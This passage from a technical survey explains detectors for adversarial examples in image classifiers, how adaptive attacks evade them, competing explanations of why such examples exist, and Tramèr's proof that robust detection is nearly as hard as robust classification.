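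Its results also vary greatly between attacks, even when the attacker ignores it. Li and Shoukry (2025) ran it on CIFAR-10 in *KoALA*, with an L∞ budget of 2/255. It caught 100% of images from PGD, 5% of those from the fast gradient sign method and 14% of those from Carlini and Wagner's attack. Xu and colleagues had reported catching every successful example from the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. The settings differed, and the round percentages suggest a small sample, so the exact numbers may not mean much.

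### Adding random noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add random noise to the image many times and look at the logits. For an input that the classifier assigns to class y, they compute a number for every other class i:

Δᵢ(x) = average over noise η of [ z(x+η)ᵢ − z(x+η)_y ] + [ z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ ]

Here z(x)ᵢ is the logit of class i. The first bracket is how far class i leads y with noise, and the second is how far y leads i without it. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 5 on a clean image and by 4.5 on average with noise. The sum is −4.5 + 5 = 0.5. If "dog" also leads by 5 on an adversarial example, but "cat" leads by 1 with noise, the sum is 1 + 5 = 6. The detector rejects an input if the sum for any class exceeds that class's threshold.

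Roth and colleagues also used the logits to recover the correct label, and gave conditions under which detection is guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, they reported a detection rate of 71.4%. They tried an attack that averages its gradients over the noise, but its success rate stayed low.

Tramèr and colleagues explain that low success rate by looking at the two brackets separately. Attacks that stop near the boundary make the first bracket large, and PGD, which maximises confidence, makes the second abnormally large. Averaging over noise lowers only the first bracket. To evade the test, an attacker needs an image whose prediction is about as stable and confident as that for an ordinary clean image.

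A simple way to do this is to match the logits of a clean image xₜ from another class, as described earlier. Tramèr and colleagues used PGD to minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖², the squared distance between the two lists of logits. The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A more compute-intensive version of the detector combines ten sources of noise and classifies thousands of noisy copies of each image. It caught only 10%, because a detector that runs more checks has to make each one more lenient to keep the same false positive rate.

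When they also averaged this new objective over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate, so the detector flagged adversarial examples less often than clean images. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), by Hosseini and colleagues, had independently presented a very similar attack.

Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the test would work with an adversarially trained classifier. Matching another class's logits is known to be hard on such networks, so their attack would probably fail, though a different one might work.

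### The cost of a second attack

Zhao and colleagues measure stability by attacking the input again. A second attack should need very few steps to change the label of an image that is already close to a decision boundary. They first used an existing method, CLEVER, to estimate the smallest perturbation that would change the label. On MNIST, the estimate averaged 3.56 for clean images and at most 0.11 for adversarial images from each of four attacks. Because the estimate took about 1,150 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, their detector instead counts the iterations an ordinary attack needs to change the label.

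One version records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this count on clean images. For a new input that takes α iterations, it computes (α − μ)/σ and rejects the input if the result is below −1.28, which corresponds to a false positive rate of about 10%. In one CIFAR-10 test, an attack based on JSMA needed an average of 6 queries for adversarial examples and 33 for clean images. With a threshold of 13 queries, the detector identified 92.6% of the adversarial examples but also rejected about a quarter of the clean images. On ImageNet, an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method needed one query for a typical adversarial example and four for a clean image. The detector identified 95% of the adversarial examples in that test and rejected about 10% of the clean images.

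Its results depend heavily on where the first attack stops. On CIFAR-10, the CLEVER estimate was 0.385 for clean images and 0.0005 for images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which stops at the boundary. It was 0.274 for images from the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of fixed size and often overshoots. With an iterative attack as the probe, the area under the ROC curve was 99.8% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 71.2% for the fast gradient sign method. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the low accuracy of their classifier, 80.3%, may explain the poor result for the fast gradient sign method.

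They also varied κ, the confidence that Carlini and Wagner's attack aims for. This table gives their results for CIFAR-10.

| Confidence κ | Smallest further change (CLEVER) | Iterations to attack again | L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 8.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 17.3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 24.5 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 34.4 | 0.99 |

Raising κ from 0 to 8 makes adversarial examples take about 25 times as much effort to attack again, and slightly more than doubles their distortion. Much of the instability these detectors measure therefore comes from the attacker choosing to stop early. At κ = 8 the images were still less stable than typical clean ones, but the attacker can raise κ further.

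Zhao and colleagues argue that this takes so much distortion that people or other defences will notice. On MNIST, their detector caught every example up to κ = 15 and missed about 3% at κ = 20. A second detector, designed to catch large distortions, caught the rest. On CIFAR-10, they tested the detector against high-confidence attacks only when it was combined with adversarial training, with an L2 limit of 1.6. The attack beat the adversarially trained classifier alone 72% of the time at κ = 0. Once they added the detector, it never succeeded more than 3% of the time.

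The CIFAR-10 result is probably due in large part to adversarial training. On an ordinary network, an attack with κ = 8 needs a distortion of only 0.99, so the attacker can increase the distortion considerably before reaching 1.6. Zhao and colleagues also considered adding the iteration count to the attacker's loss, but dismissed this as infeasible because the count has no gradient. An attacker might get around that with a smooth substitute, as attackers have done with other defences. No independent re-test seems to have appeared.

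### Comparing classifiers or altered copies

*Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, which compares the original classifier with a second one whose decision boundaries differ slightly. The method is based on evidence that attacks tend to push images towards places where the boundary curves sharply. If the second classifier has flatter boundaries there and similar ones elsewhere, the two should agree on clean images and disagree on adversarial ones.

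To get such a classifier, they split each image into four smaller ones that hold its coarse structure and its fine detail in different directions, then train the second network on a weighted average of the four. They discard information deliberately in the averaging because, in their analysis, a reversible transformation does not guarantee that the classifiers will disagree on adversarial examples.

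They prove that, on data from bell-shaped distributions, two simple types of classifier that nearly agree on clean data are likely to disagree on adversarial examples. In a simulation with ten classes, the disagreement was 1.6 times the limit for clean data with a probability of at least 95%. This analysis does not cover an attacker who targets both classifiers, as Bryniarski and colleagues did when they evaded the detector.

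BEYOND, a detector from 2022, compares an image with altered copies called neighbours, such as crops and recoloured versions. It uses a separate network that learned to describe images without labels, and rejects an input if too few neighbours get the same label as the input or too few have a similar internal description. In the original paper's experiments, it beat earlier detectors by a wide margin, especially against adaptive attacks. To evade it, an attacker would have to find an image whose neighbours also look like the wrong class to both networks. This probably takes more distortion than fooling one classifier, but the attacker can average over crops and colour changes just as over noise.

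### Two decision rules and a guarantee

Li and Shoukry's KoALA, from October 2025, classifies each image by two rules and rejects it if they disagree, without disturbing the image or the network. It uses the network's last hidden layer to turn an image into an embedding p, a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. Each class has a prototype c, which in the CIFAR-10 system is the average embedding of that class's training images. Both rules pick the class with the nearest prototype, but they measure distance differently.

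The first rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ cᵢ · log(cᵢ/pᵢ), which responds to small changes spread over many features. The second counts the features where |cᵢ − pᵢ| exceeds 0.75 times its average over all features. It is meant to respond to large changes in a few features.

Suppose the embedding is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the prototype for "cat" is (0.23, 0.27, 0.23, 0.27) and the prototype for "dog" is (0.28, 0.28, 0.28, 0.16). The KL divergence is 0.003 for "cat" and 0.024 for "dog", so the first rule gives "cat". The second rule counts the features whose difference from the prototype exceeds 0.75 times the average difference. The embedding differs from the "cat" prototype by 0.02 in every feature, so all four count. It differs from the "dog" prototype by 0.03 in three features and 0.09 in one, an average of 0.045, so only the last counts. The second rule therefore gives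 "dog", and the system rejects the image because the two rules disagree. The second rule is an odd measure of distance because it depends on how the difference is spread over the features and ignores its overall size.

Li and Shoukry offer a proof that, under certain conditions, no attack can make both rules predict the same wrong class. The attacker has to push the embedding towards the wrong prototype to change the first rule's answer, and move some features a long way to change the second's. If the total change is limited and the prototypes are far enough apart, the attacker can't do both.

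The conditions are fairly demanding. Both rules must label the clean image correctly. The attack may move the embedding only a limited total distance and change no feature by more than 3/16 of its original value. The prototypes of the true class and the attacker's class must also differ in at least one feature by more than a threshold that depends on the image and on how far the attack can move its embedding.

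The table shows how often the conditions held in tests with PGD on 5,000 images from each dataset. (Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.) An attack counts as stopped if the system rejects the image or still labels it correctly. A clean image counts as an error if the system rejects or mislabels it.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Images meeting the conditions | Attacks stopped on the other images | Errors on the other clean images |
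|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3,345 (67%) | 42% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 2,967 (59%) | 45% | 13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 2/255 | 510 (10%) | 84% | 49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 4/255 | 556 (11%) | 80% | 50% |

On the images that met the conditions, the system stopped every attack. It also made no errors on clean inputs, which follows from the conditions because they require both rules to label the clean image correctly. An extended version, which adds a third rule and includes a code for each class in the embedding, stopped 97% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget.

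The guarantee is much weaker than it sounds, even for images that meet the conditions. Its bound applies to changes in the embedding, while an attacker's budget limits changes to pixels, and a network can turn a tiny change in pixels into a large change in the embedding. The gap between prototypes also depends on which wrong class the attacker picks, so an image is safe only if the gap is large enough for every wrong class. The stronger attack may have reached different classes, which could explain why the count for Tiny-ImageNet rises with the budget even though the conditions become stricter. A defender who receives an altered image doesn't know the clean embedding, so they can't check whether the guarantee applies.

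The proof also lets the threshold in the second rule vary from image to image, while the detector fixes it at 0.75. One step looks wrong. It replaces log(1 + δᵢ/pᵢ) with the larger quantity δᵢ/pᵢ, where δᵢ is the change in feature i, and multiplies by the difference between the two prototypes in that feature. The resulting upper bound holds only if that difference is never negative, but it must be negative for some features because both prototypes add up to 1. The error is small when the changes are small, and the proof may be repairable.

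## Why stable distinguishing features are hard to find

Detectors look for very different things, from traces of known attacks to unstable predictions. Attackers evaded most of them by finding out what the detector measures and searching for an adversarial example that has a normal value on that measure. This works so often partly because of what the word "adversarial" means and partly because of how neural networks represent images.

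### A class without its own appearance

Unlike the class "dog", the class "adversarial" isn't defined by any visible trait. Whether an image belongs to it depends on the classifier, since an image that fools one network may be harmless to another.

Machine learning normally relies on new inputs resembling the training data. A detector's inputs stop resembling its training data once an attacker learns about the detector, because the attacker will send only images that fool the classifier and pass the detector. Spammers adapt to filters similarly, but a spam message still has to advertise something, which limits how far the spammer can reword it.

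In this setting, the attacker has only two constraints: the image must stay close to a clean one, and the classifier must misclassify it. A distinguishing feature can be stable only if it follows from these constraints. Closeness is little help to a detector, which has no access to the clean image. Knowing that the classifier was wrong would be enough to reject the image, but checking this requires the correct label, and a defender who could reliably find that label wouldn't need the classifier. Designers of detectors therefore look for a third property and hope that it always accompanies the other two.

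### Features with the classifier's own weakness

Most detectors compute this third property with a neural network, either the classifier or another network trained on similar images. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors and found that those using a second network, or extra layers, to recognise adversarial examples were the least effective. This didn't surprise them, since an attacker who can fool one network can probably fool a second.

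Detectors that worked directly on pixels also failed. Carlini and Wagner point out that people use neural networks because simple functions of the pixels reveal little about what an image shows. A simple function is therefore also unlikely to reveal that a classifier has labelled a dog as a cat. Features rich enough to capture an image's content mostly come from neural networks, which an attacker can fool.

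### The effect of dimension

In the two-dimensional example, the classifier computed x₁ + 4·x₂, and a detector that rejected any |x₂| above 0.1 forced the attacker to move the clean point by 0.608 instead of 0.243. Real images have thousands of coordinates, and it takes only two more to make this detector useless. Suppose the classifier computes

x₁ + 4·(x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

and the clean point has x₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere, so its score is again 1. The shortest route to a score of zero changes each coordinate in proportion to its weight. The squared weights add up to 1 + 3 · 16 = 49, so x₁ falls by 1/49 ≈ 0.020 and each of the others by 4/49 ≈ 0.082. A limit of 0.1 on each coordinate never triggers, even though the attacker took no account of it.

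The defender could limit the total length of the change to 0.1 instead. This catches the attack above, which has length 1/√49 ≈ 0.143. But with N coordinates of weight 4, the attack's length is 1/√(1 + 16N), which is below 0.1 for N = 7. With 100 such coordinates, the length is 0.025, and each of them changes by only 0.0025. Random noise of the same length would typically change the score by about 0.1, a tenth of the change the attack produces.

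A tighter limit helps only until it starts to reject clean inputs. If each of the 100 coordinates normally varies by about 0.01, clean inputs have a length of about 0.1 in these coordinates. The attack raises this to about 0.103, which is well within the normal variation.

Adding a second classifier gives limited protection. Suppose the system rejects every input on which two classifiers disagree, and the second relies on x₁ and 100 coordinates that the first ignores. Fooling the second classifier alone also takes a change of length 0.025. The two changes are almost at right angles, so their sum has a length of only about 0.035. By the same rule, the defender would need about sixteen such classifiers to raise the length to 0.1. If the second classifier relies on the same coordinates as the first, the original attack fools both.

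Real networks are not linear, so these numbers illustrate the effect without predicting its size.

### Rare errors on and off the manifold

Researchers still disagree about what adversarial examples are, and the answer determines whether some third property always accompanies them. Szegedy and colleagues, who described them in neural networks in 2013, suggested that they occupy pockets of very low probability, which would explain why they almost never turn up in a test set. A related account, which underlies distance-based detectors, places them off the manifold of natural images. If either account is right, a sufficiently accurate model of clean data would expose them.

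In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested the manifold account on artificial data whose manifold they knew exactly. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with a common centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. Each point's class is the sphere it lies on, and all points on a sphere are equally likely. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million new ones.

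They then attacked the network with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so an altered point stays on the manifold and keeps its true class. The nearest errors it found were on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Although these errors are extremely rare as a group, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested, each one is exactly as probable as any clean point on the same sphere. A detector that estimates density or distance from the manifold therefore can't distinguish the errors from clean points.

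Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors on a sphere have to be close to most other points. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point is usually within a few multiples of 1/√n of zero, so nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. The errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a single cap around a pole, and even a small share of the surface makes a cap that reaches almost to the equator. If μ is the share of errors, the average distance to the nearest one is at most about

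Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 1% errors in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

They conclude that, on this dataset, there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic" of an adversarial example, because most errors are a small step away from some correctly classified point. They are more cautious about real images. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of images but is on average 6.59 away from them. For an actual network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3. Geometry alone doesn't force errors on MNIST to be that close, so something about how networks learn must also contribute.

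### Fragile features that really do predict the class

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that networks learn patterns that are informative but easy to reverse. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if the average of y · f(x) over clean images x is positive. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker alters every image, within the budget, to make y · f(x) as small as possible. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, robust or not, including patterns that people cannot see.

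In the example with 100 small coordinates, suppose their sum is usually about 0.25 in class A and −0.25 in class B, so the sum is useful for classification. An attacker can turn 0.25 into −0.25 by lowering each coordinate by only 0.005. The new sum is normal for class B, so a detector that rejected it would also reject clean members of B.

To test their account, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images that all appear to have the wrong label. They perturbed each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. A person looking through the dataset would see, for example, a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They picked the targets at random in one version of the dataset and by a fixed rule in the other, such as always choosing "cat" for dogs. Under the fixed rule, a classifier that relied on the visible content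 would consistently learn the wrong label.

They trained new classifiers on these images alone and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images. (Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet.)

| Training data | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues |
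|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A classifier that learned only the visible content of the fixed-rule images would do worse, because it would label every dog a cat. The perturbations must therefore contain information that also helps predict the target class in clean images.

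If so, an attacker who gets a picture of a dog classified as a cat adds the same kind of evidence that real cat pictures contain. The image is still unusual because it combines that evidence with a visible dog. A detector would have to recognise the visible content reliably to notice the conflict, and the classifier failed to do that.

On this account, a second network also makes a poor detector because networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar fragile features. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-rule images, the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

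### Adversarial examples of two kinds

Adversarial examples can have causes other than fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed some that don't exploit fragile features, and that a new classifier learns nothing useful from these. Crawford and colleagues call such examples bugs and measured how common they are.

For each adversarial example made for one network, they gave the clean and the altered image to four others, trained in the same way from different random starting points. Their measure is 0 if the four networks' average prediction doesn't change, and 1 if it changes as much as it typically does between clean images of the two classes. A low value means that the attacker exploited a quirk of one network, and a high value means that the attacker altered features on which all of them rely. (This assumes that networks trained from different starting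 points end up with similar decision boundaries, and the two kinds shade into each other.)

A stability detector should catch bugs. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made examples that did not transfer to the other networks, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured them. About 86% went back to their original label, whereas 95% of the examples from an ordinary PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 kept the attacker's label.

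Bugs are common only among very small perturbations. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the share of successful adversarial examples with a value below 0.1 was 40% at a budget of 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the budget that many detector tests use. A detector that caught every bug would therefore miss almost all successful examples at 8/255. Attackers also don't need a budget that large to alter the shared features, since the smallest change that did so averaged 0.013 per input value, or about 3/255.

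Based on these figures, both sides of the older dispute are partly right. Some adversarial examples lie in odd pockets of input space specific to one network, and a detector may find them, but an attacker can avoid that kind by changing the image a little more.

### Overlapping representations

Newer accounts look at how a network stores what it has learned, and often describe a layer's activations as a sum of directions, one for each property the network recognises. A layer with 20 activations can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But it can represent 100 properties with slightly overlapping directions if most of those properties are absent from any given image. Researchers call this superposition.

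The drawback is interference, which means that activating one property slightly activates those that overlap with it. Suppose a property overlaps with 100 others by 0.05 each. An attacker who activates each of the others by 0.1 raises the first property's activation by 100 · 0.1 · 0.05 = 0.5, although each contributes only 0.005.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small networks that compress 100 properties into 20 activations and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. On a standard ImageNet classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of superposition.

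Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps between feature directions to calculate the best attack on small artificial classifiers. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (identical directions score 1 and random ones about 0). The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of feature directions became more alike. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, though other causes exist.

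Superposition may also explain what happens to fragile features during adversarial training. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the weak ones. Elimadi made the weak features 30 times weaker than the strong ones, so much of this result may come from how the data was constructed.

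Superposition, as an explanation of adversarial examples, offers more hope for detection than fragile features alone. In Gorton and Lewis's small networks, a clean input activated few properties, while an adversarial one activated many interfering properties at once. Stevinson and colleagues note that attackers can produce combinations that never occur in natural data. A detector could look for such combinations. However, nobody has a complete list of the directions that represent these properties in a real network, and an attacker who knew about the detector could search for a perturbation that activates fewer interfering properties. How much extra distortion this would require seems to be unknown.

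### Creating a difference

Some researchers, unable to find a stable difference, have tried to create one. In 2020, Shan and colleagues proposed planting a weakness, called a trapdoor, in the classifier. The defender trains the classifier to assign a certain class to any image with a certain small pattern added. Ordinary attacks aimed at that class then tend to move towards the pattern, because it is the easiest way to reach the class. The detector rejects images that produce internal activations similar to those produced by the pattern.

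In the example with 100 coordinates, a trapdoor would be one more coordinate with a weight of 200. An ordinary attack would then need a perturbation of length only 0.005, nearly all of it in the new coordinate, where a detector could easily spot it. But an attacker who leaves that coordinate alone can still succeed with a perturbation of length 0.025, the same as before the trapdoor was added. The honeypot defence uses such trapdoors, and Bryniarski and colleagues evaded it almost every time.

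A more ambitious approach is to train the network to separate adversarial inputs from real ones. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, examined the last layer of several networks, some of which had detectors. In that layer, adversarial images labelled "3" formed their own cluster, but it overlapped with the cluster of real 3s. A detector that measures distance in that layer can't tell the two apart while they overlap.

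They therefore trained a network to separate them. Each class has a fixed centre in the last layer, with an extra centre for adversarial examples. At every training step, an attack alters images to try to move them close to the centre of a wrong class. Training pulls the images that get there towards the extra centre, while the rest keep their original label and are pulled back towards their own class. In use, the system picks the nearest class centre and rejects the input if that centre is too far away.

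The table shows how often attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.03 and thresholds set for 1% false positives. Joe and colleagues designed each attack to target both the detector and the classifier. They turned the two adversarially trained classifiers into detectors by rejecting low-confidence inputs.

| System | Targeted attack | Untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adversarial cluster | 19% | 40% |
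| Same design without that cluster | 28% | 55% |
| Adversarial training, Madry and colleagues | 15% | 44% |
| Adversarial training, TRADES | 11% | 40% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98% | 100% |
| Feature squeezing | 100% | 100% |

The extra cluster made the design harder to attack, and both versions did far better than detectors added to an ordinary classifier. Against these L∞ attacks, the full system was no better overall than adversarial training with a confidence threshold. But Joe and colleagues also tested perturbations limited by other distance measures, and report that their system outperformed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 across all of these tests. They argue that adversarial training weakens against kinds of perturbation it did not cover. Much of their system's protection probably comes from the failed attacks, which it learns to label correctly, as adversarial training would.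 Joe and colleagues also designed the attacks themselves, so the attacks' true success rates may be higher.

### Features that could still exist

A long list of broken detectors doesn't prove that no distinguishing feature exists. Carlini and Wagner claim only that "so far, there are no known intrinsic properties" that separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. Many of the detectors also rely on similar networks trained on the same few datasets, so their failures aren't fully independent evidence.

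The first version of the 100-coordinate example shows how a good feature can be overlooked. Limits on each coordinate and on total length both missed the attack, even though it lowers the sum of the 100 coordinates by 0.25. If each coordinate varies independently by about 0.01, the sum varies by only about 0.1. A detector that rejects sums more than 0.2 from zero would flag about 5% of clean inputs and force the attacker to lower x₁ as well. The attack's length would then have to be about 0.201, eight times what it was before.

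The concentric spheres also have a stable distinguishing feature, despite what Gilmer and colleagues say about identifying characteristics. A point's distance from the centre gives its true class, so a detector could measure that distance and reject every point the network misclassifies. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* describes a method that finds a robust feature without being given any information about the centre.

 

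The method in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) relies on the fact that two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r·√2 apart. For two concentric spheres of radii 1 and 1.3, this distance is about 1.41 on the inner sphere and 1.84 on the outer one. If we link every pair of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41, the inner points form one large group and the outer points stay isolated. A small perturbation doesn't change whether a point is in the group or isolated.

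By definition, an adversarial photograph still shows a person the original object while the classifier gives a different answer. This disagreement is a distinguishing feature, and comparing the classifier's answer with a person's would catch nearly every attack. But a program that made this comparison would itself have to recognise the object despite the perturbation. Breaking more detectors cannot establish whether an easier method of detection would work.

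## The proof that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

In 2022, Tramèr proved that any detector that withstands every perturbation up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to ε/2 without rejecting any input. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, even for detectors that nobody has attacked, though the classifier may need an impossible amount of computation.

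### Risk with and without a reject option

Let x be a random clean input, y its true label, f the system and ⊥ the answer "reject". Tramèr defines three error rates:

Risk: the probability that f(x) ≠ y

Robust risk at ε: the probability that some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ≠ y

Robust risk with detection at ε: the probability that f(x) ≠ y, or that some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε has f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥}

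Suppose a system with a detector mislabels or rejects 5 of 100 clean images. Both count as errors, so the risk is 5%. For another 15 images, some permitted alteration evades the detector and is mislabelled. The robust risk with detection is therefore 20%, and the robust accuracy with detection is 80%.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has risk α, and robust risk with detection β at distance ε. The theorem says that one can turn it into a classifier with risk at most α, and robust risk at most β at distance ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

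1. Run the detector. If it accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

Suppose a clean point at 0 on a line has label A. The detector answers A for points within 0.3 of it, rejects points between 0.3 and 1 away, and answers B for points farther away, so it is robust at ε = 1. An attacker moves the clean point to 0.5, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 1. The detector accepts only the points between 0 and 0.3 in that range and labels them all A, so the classifier answers A.

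If the attacker moves the point to 0.6, the search covers 0.1 to 1.1. It can now find points labelled A and points labelled B, so the classifier may output either label. A shorter search wouldn't work because it might find only rejected points, such as those within 0.1 of 0.5.

The general proof follows the same steps. Take a clean input x on which the detector is robust at ε, and any altered version x̂ within ε/2 of x. If the detector accepts x̂, its label must be correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Whatever input x′ the search returns,

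d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts x′, which is within ε of x, so the detector's label for x′ must also be correct. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every input where the detector is robust at ε, so its robust risk is at most β. Its risk on clean inputs is at most α because it outputs the detector's label on every clean input that the detector accepts.

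In general, nobody can improve on the factor of two. Suppose the only clean points are 0, with label A, and 1.2, with label B. A detector that accepts only these two points is robust at ε = 1. No classifier can be robust at that distance, because 0.6 is within 1 of both points and can have only one label.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

Engineers have long known a similar result about sending messages over a noisy line. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver gets something like 010 or 110, which is neither message, so the receiver can tell that an error occurred. To correct the error, the receiver picks the nearest valid message. This works after one flip, but if two flips turn 000 into 110, the receiver wrongly picks 111, so the code can detect up to two errors but correct only one.

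In Tramèr's version, clean inputs correspond to valid messages and the perturbation to noise. His classifier corrects errors much as the receiver does, except that it can use any accepted input within ε/2, not just the nearest. An engineer can choose valid messages that are far apart and easy to decode, but the designer of an image classifier can't choose what dogs and cats look like.

### From a classifier to a detector

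The converse turns a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 into a detector whose risk and robust risk with detection at distance ε are both at most β. The detector runs the classifier on an input x̂, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for a point that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise it outputs the classifier's label for x̂.

On the line, suppose the classifier labels points up to 0.6 as A and points beyond as B. An attacker moves the clean point from 0 to 1, which is labelled B. The detector searches from 0.5 to 1.5, finds points labelled A, and rejects the input. The attacker has to move the point past 1.1 to get B accepted.

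The proof uses the point halfway between x and x̂. If the classifier is robust on x, it gives this midpoint the correct label. If the detector accepts x̂ with a wrong label, every point within ε/2 of x̂, including the midpoint, must have that wrong label, which is a contradiction.

Tramèr states the converse for any metric, which is slightly too broad, because some metrics have no midpoints. The three-digit code is a counterexample if distance is the number of flipped digits. It corrects one flip and distances are whole numbers, so it is also robust at distance 1.5. The converse would then imply that it can detect three flips, but three flips turn 000 into 111, which is a valid message. L2 and L∞ always have midpoints, so this doesn't affect the usual image experiments.

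Converting a detector into a classifier does not reduce clean accuracy. The reverse construction does, because the resulting detector rejects every clean input that lies too close to a decision boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, tried an approximate version of the converse. They took an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and rejected any image whose label an ordinary attack could change within 2/255. This resembles the stability detectors described earlier, but it starts from a classifier that already has some robustness. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy was 44.8% without rejection and 63.4% with it, against an attack designed for the combination. However, another table in the paper gives 45.8% instead of 63.4% for what seems to be the same kind of model under the same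 attack, which would reduce the gain from 19 points to one. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

### What the theorem leaves open

Under the theorem, a detector may still do considerably better than a classifier at the same budget, so robust detection is not impossible and a reject option is not useless. In 2022, the best classifiers had a robust accuracy of about 79% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and Palumbo and colleagues put the record at 8/255 at 66.6%. If those figures are comparable, using the converse to turn the best 4/255 classifier into a detector at 8/255 would give a robust accuracy about 12 points higher than the best classifier's at 8/255.

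The theorem also does not give a practical classifier. To classify one rejected CIFAR-10 image at a budget of 4/255, the search may have to check about 10²⁹³¹ images, since each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels. Gradient descent could search faster but might miss the accepted images.

Such an approximate search would still be a useful test of a detector. If it starts from an altered image within ε/2 of the clean one and finds an accepted image with the wrong label, the accepted image is within ε of the clean one. It is then an adversarial example that evades the detector, which disproves the claim of robustness on that input.

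The classifier needs no additional training data because it uses the trained detector unchanged and does all its extra computation when it receives an input. Results about how much data robust classification needs therefore also apply to detection, with the distance doubled, as do some results about the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. For certain artificial tasks, Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have high robust risk at some distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have high robust risk at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper has ε/2 here, which appears to be a slip.) Proofs that robust classification takes too much computation do not apply to detection, because the constructed classifier can use unlimited computation.

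### Whether a strong detection claim should be surprising

Tramèr asks readers to imagine two new defences for CIFAR-10, a classifier with a claimed robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255 and a detector with a claimed 90% at 8/255. Researchers would immediately doubt the classifier, because the record was 79%. They would probably be less suspicious of the detector, even though the claim for the detector implies the claim for the classifier if there is no limit on computation.

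An obvious objection is that a classifier with enough computation to search 10²⁹³¹ images might easily beat the record, which would make the robustness claimed for the detector unremarkable. Tramèr doesn't know whether this is true, but he gives several reasons to doubt it.

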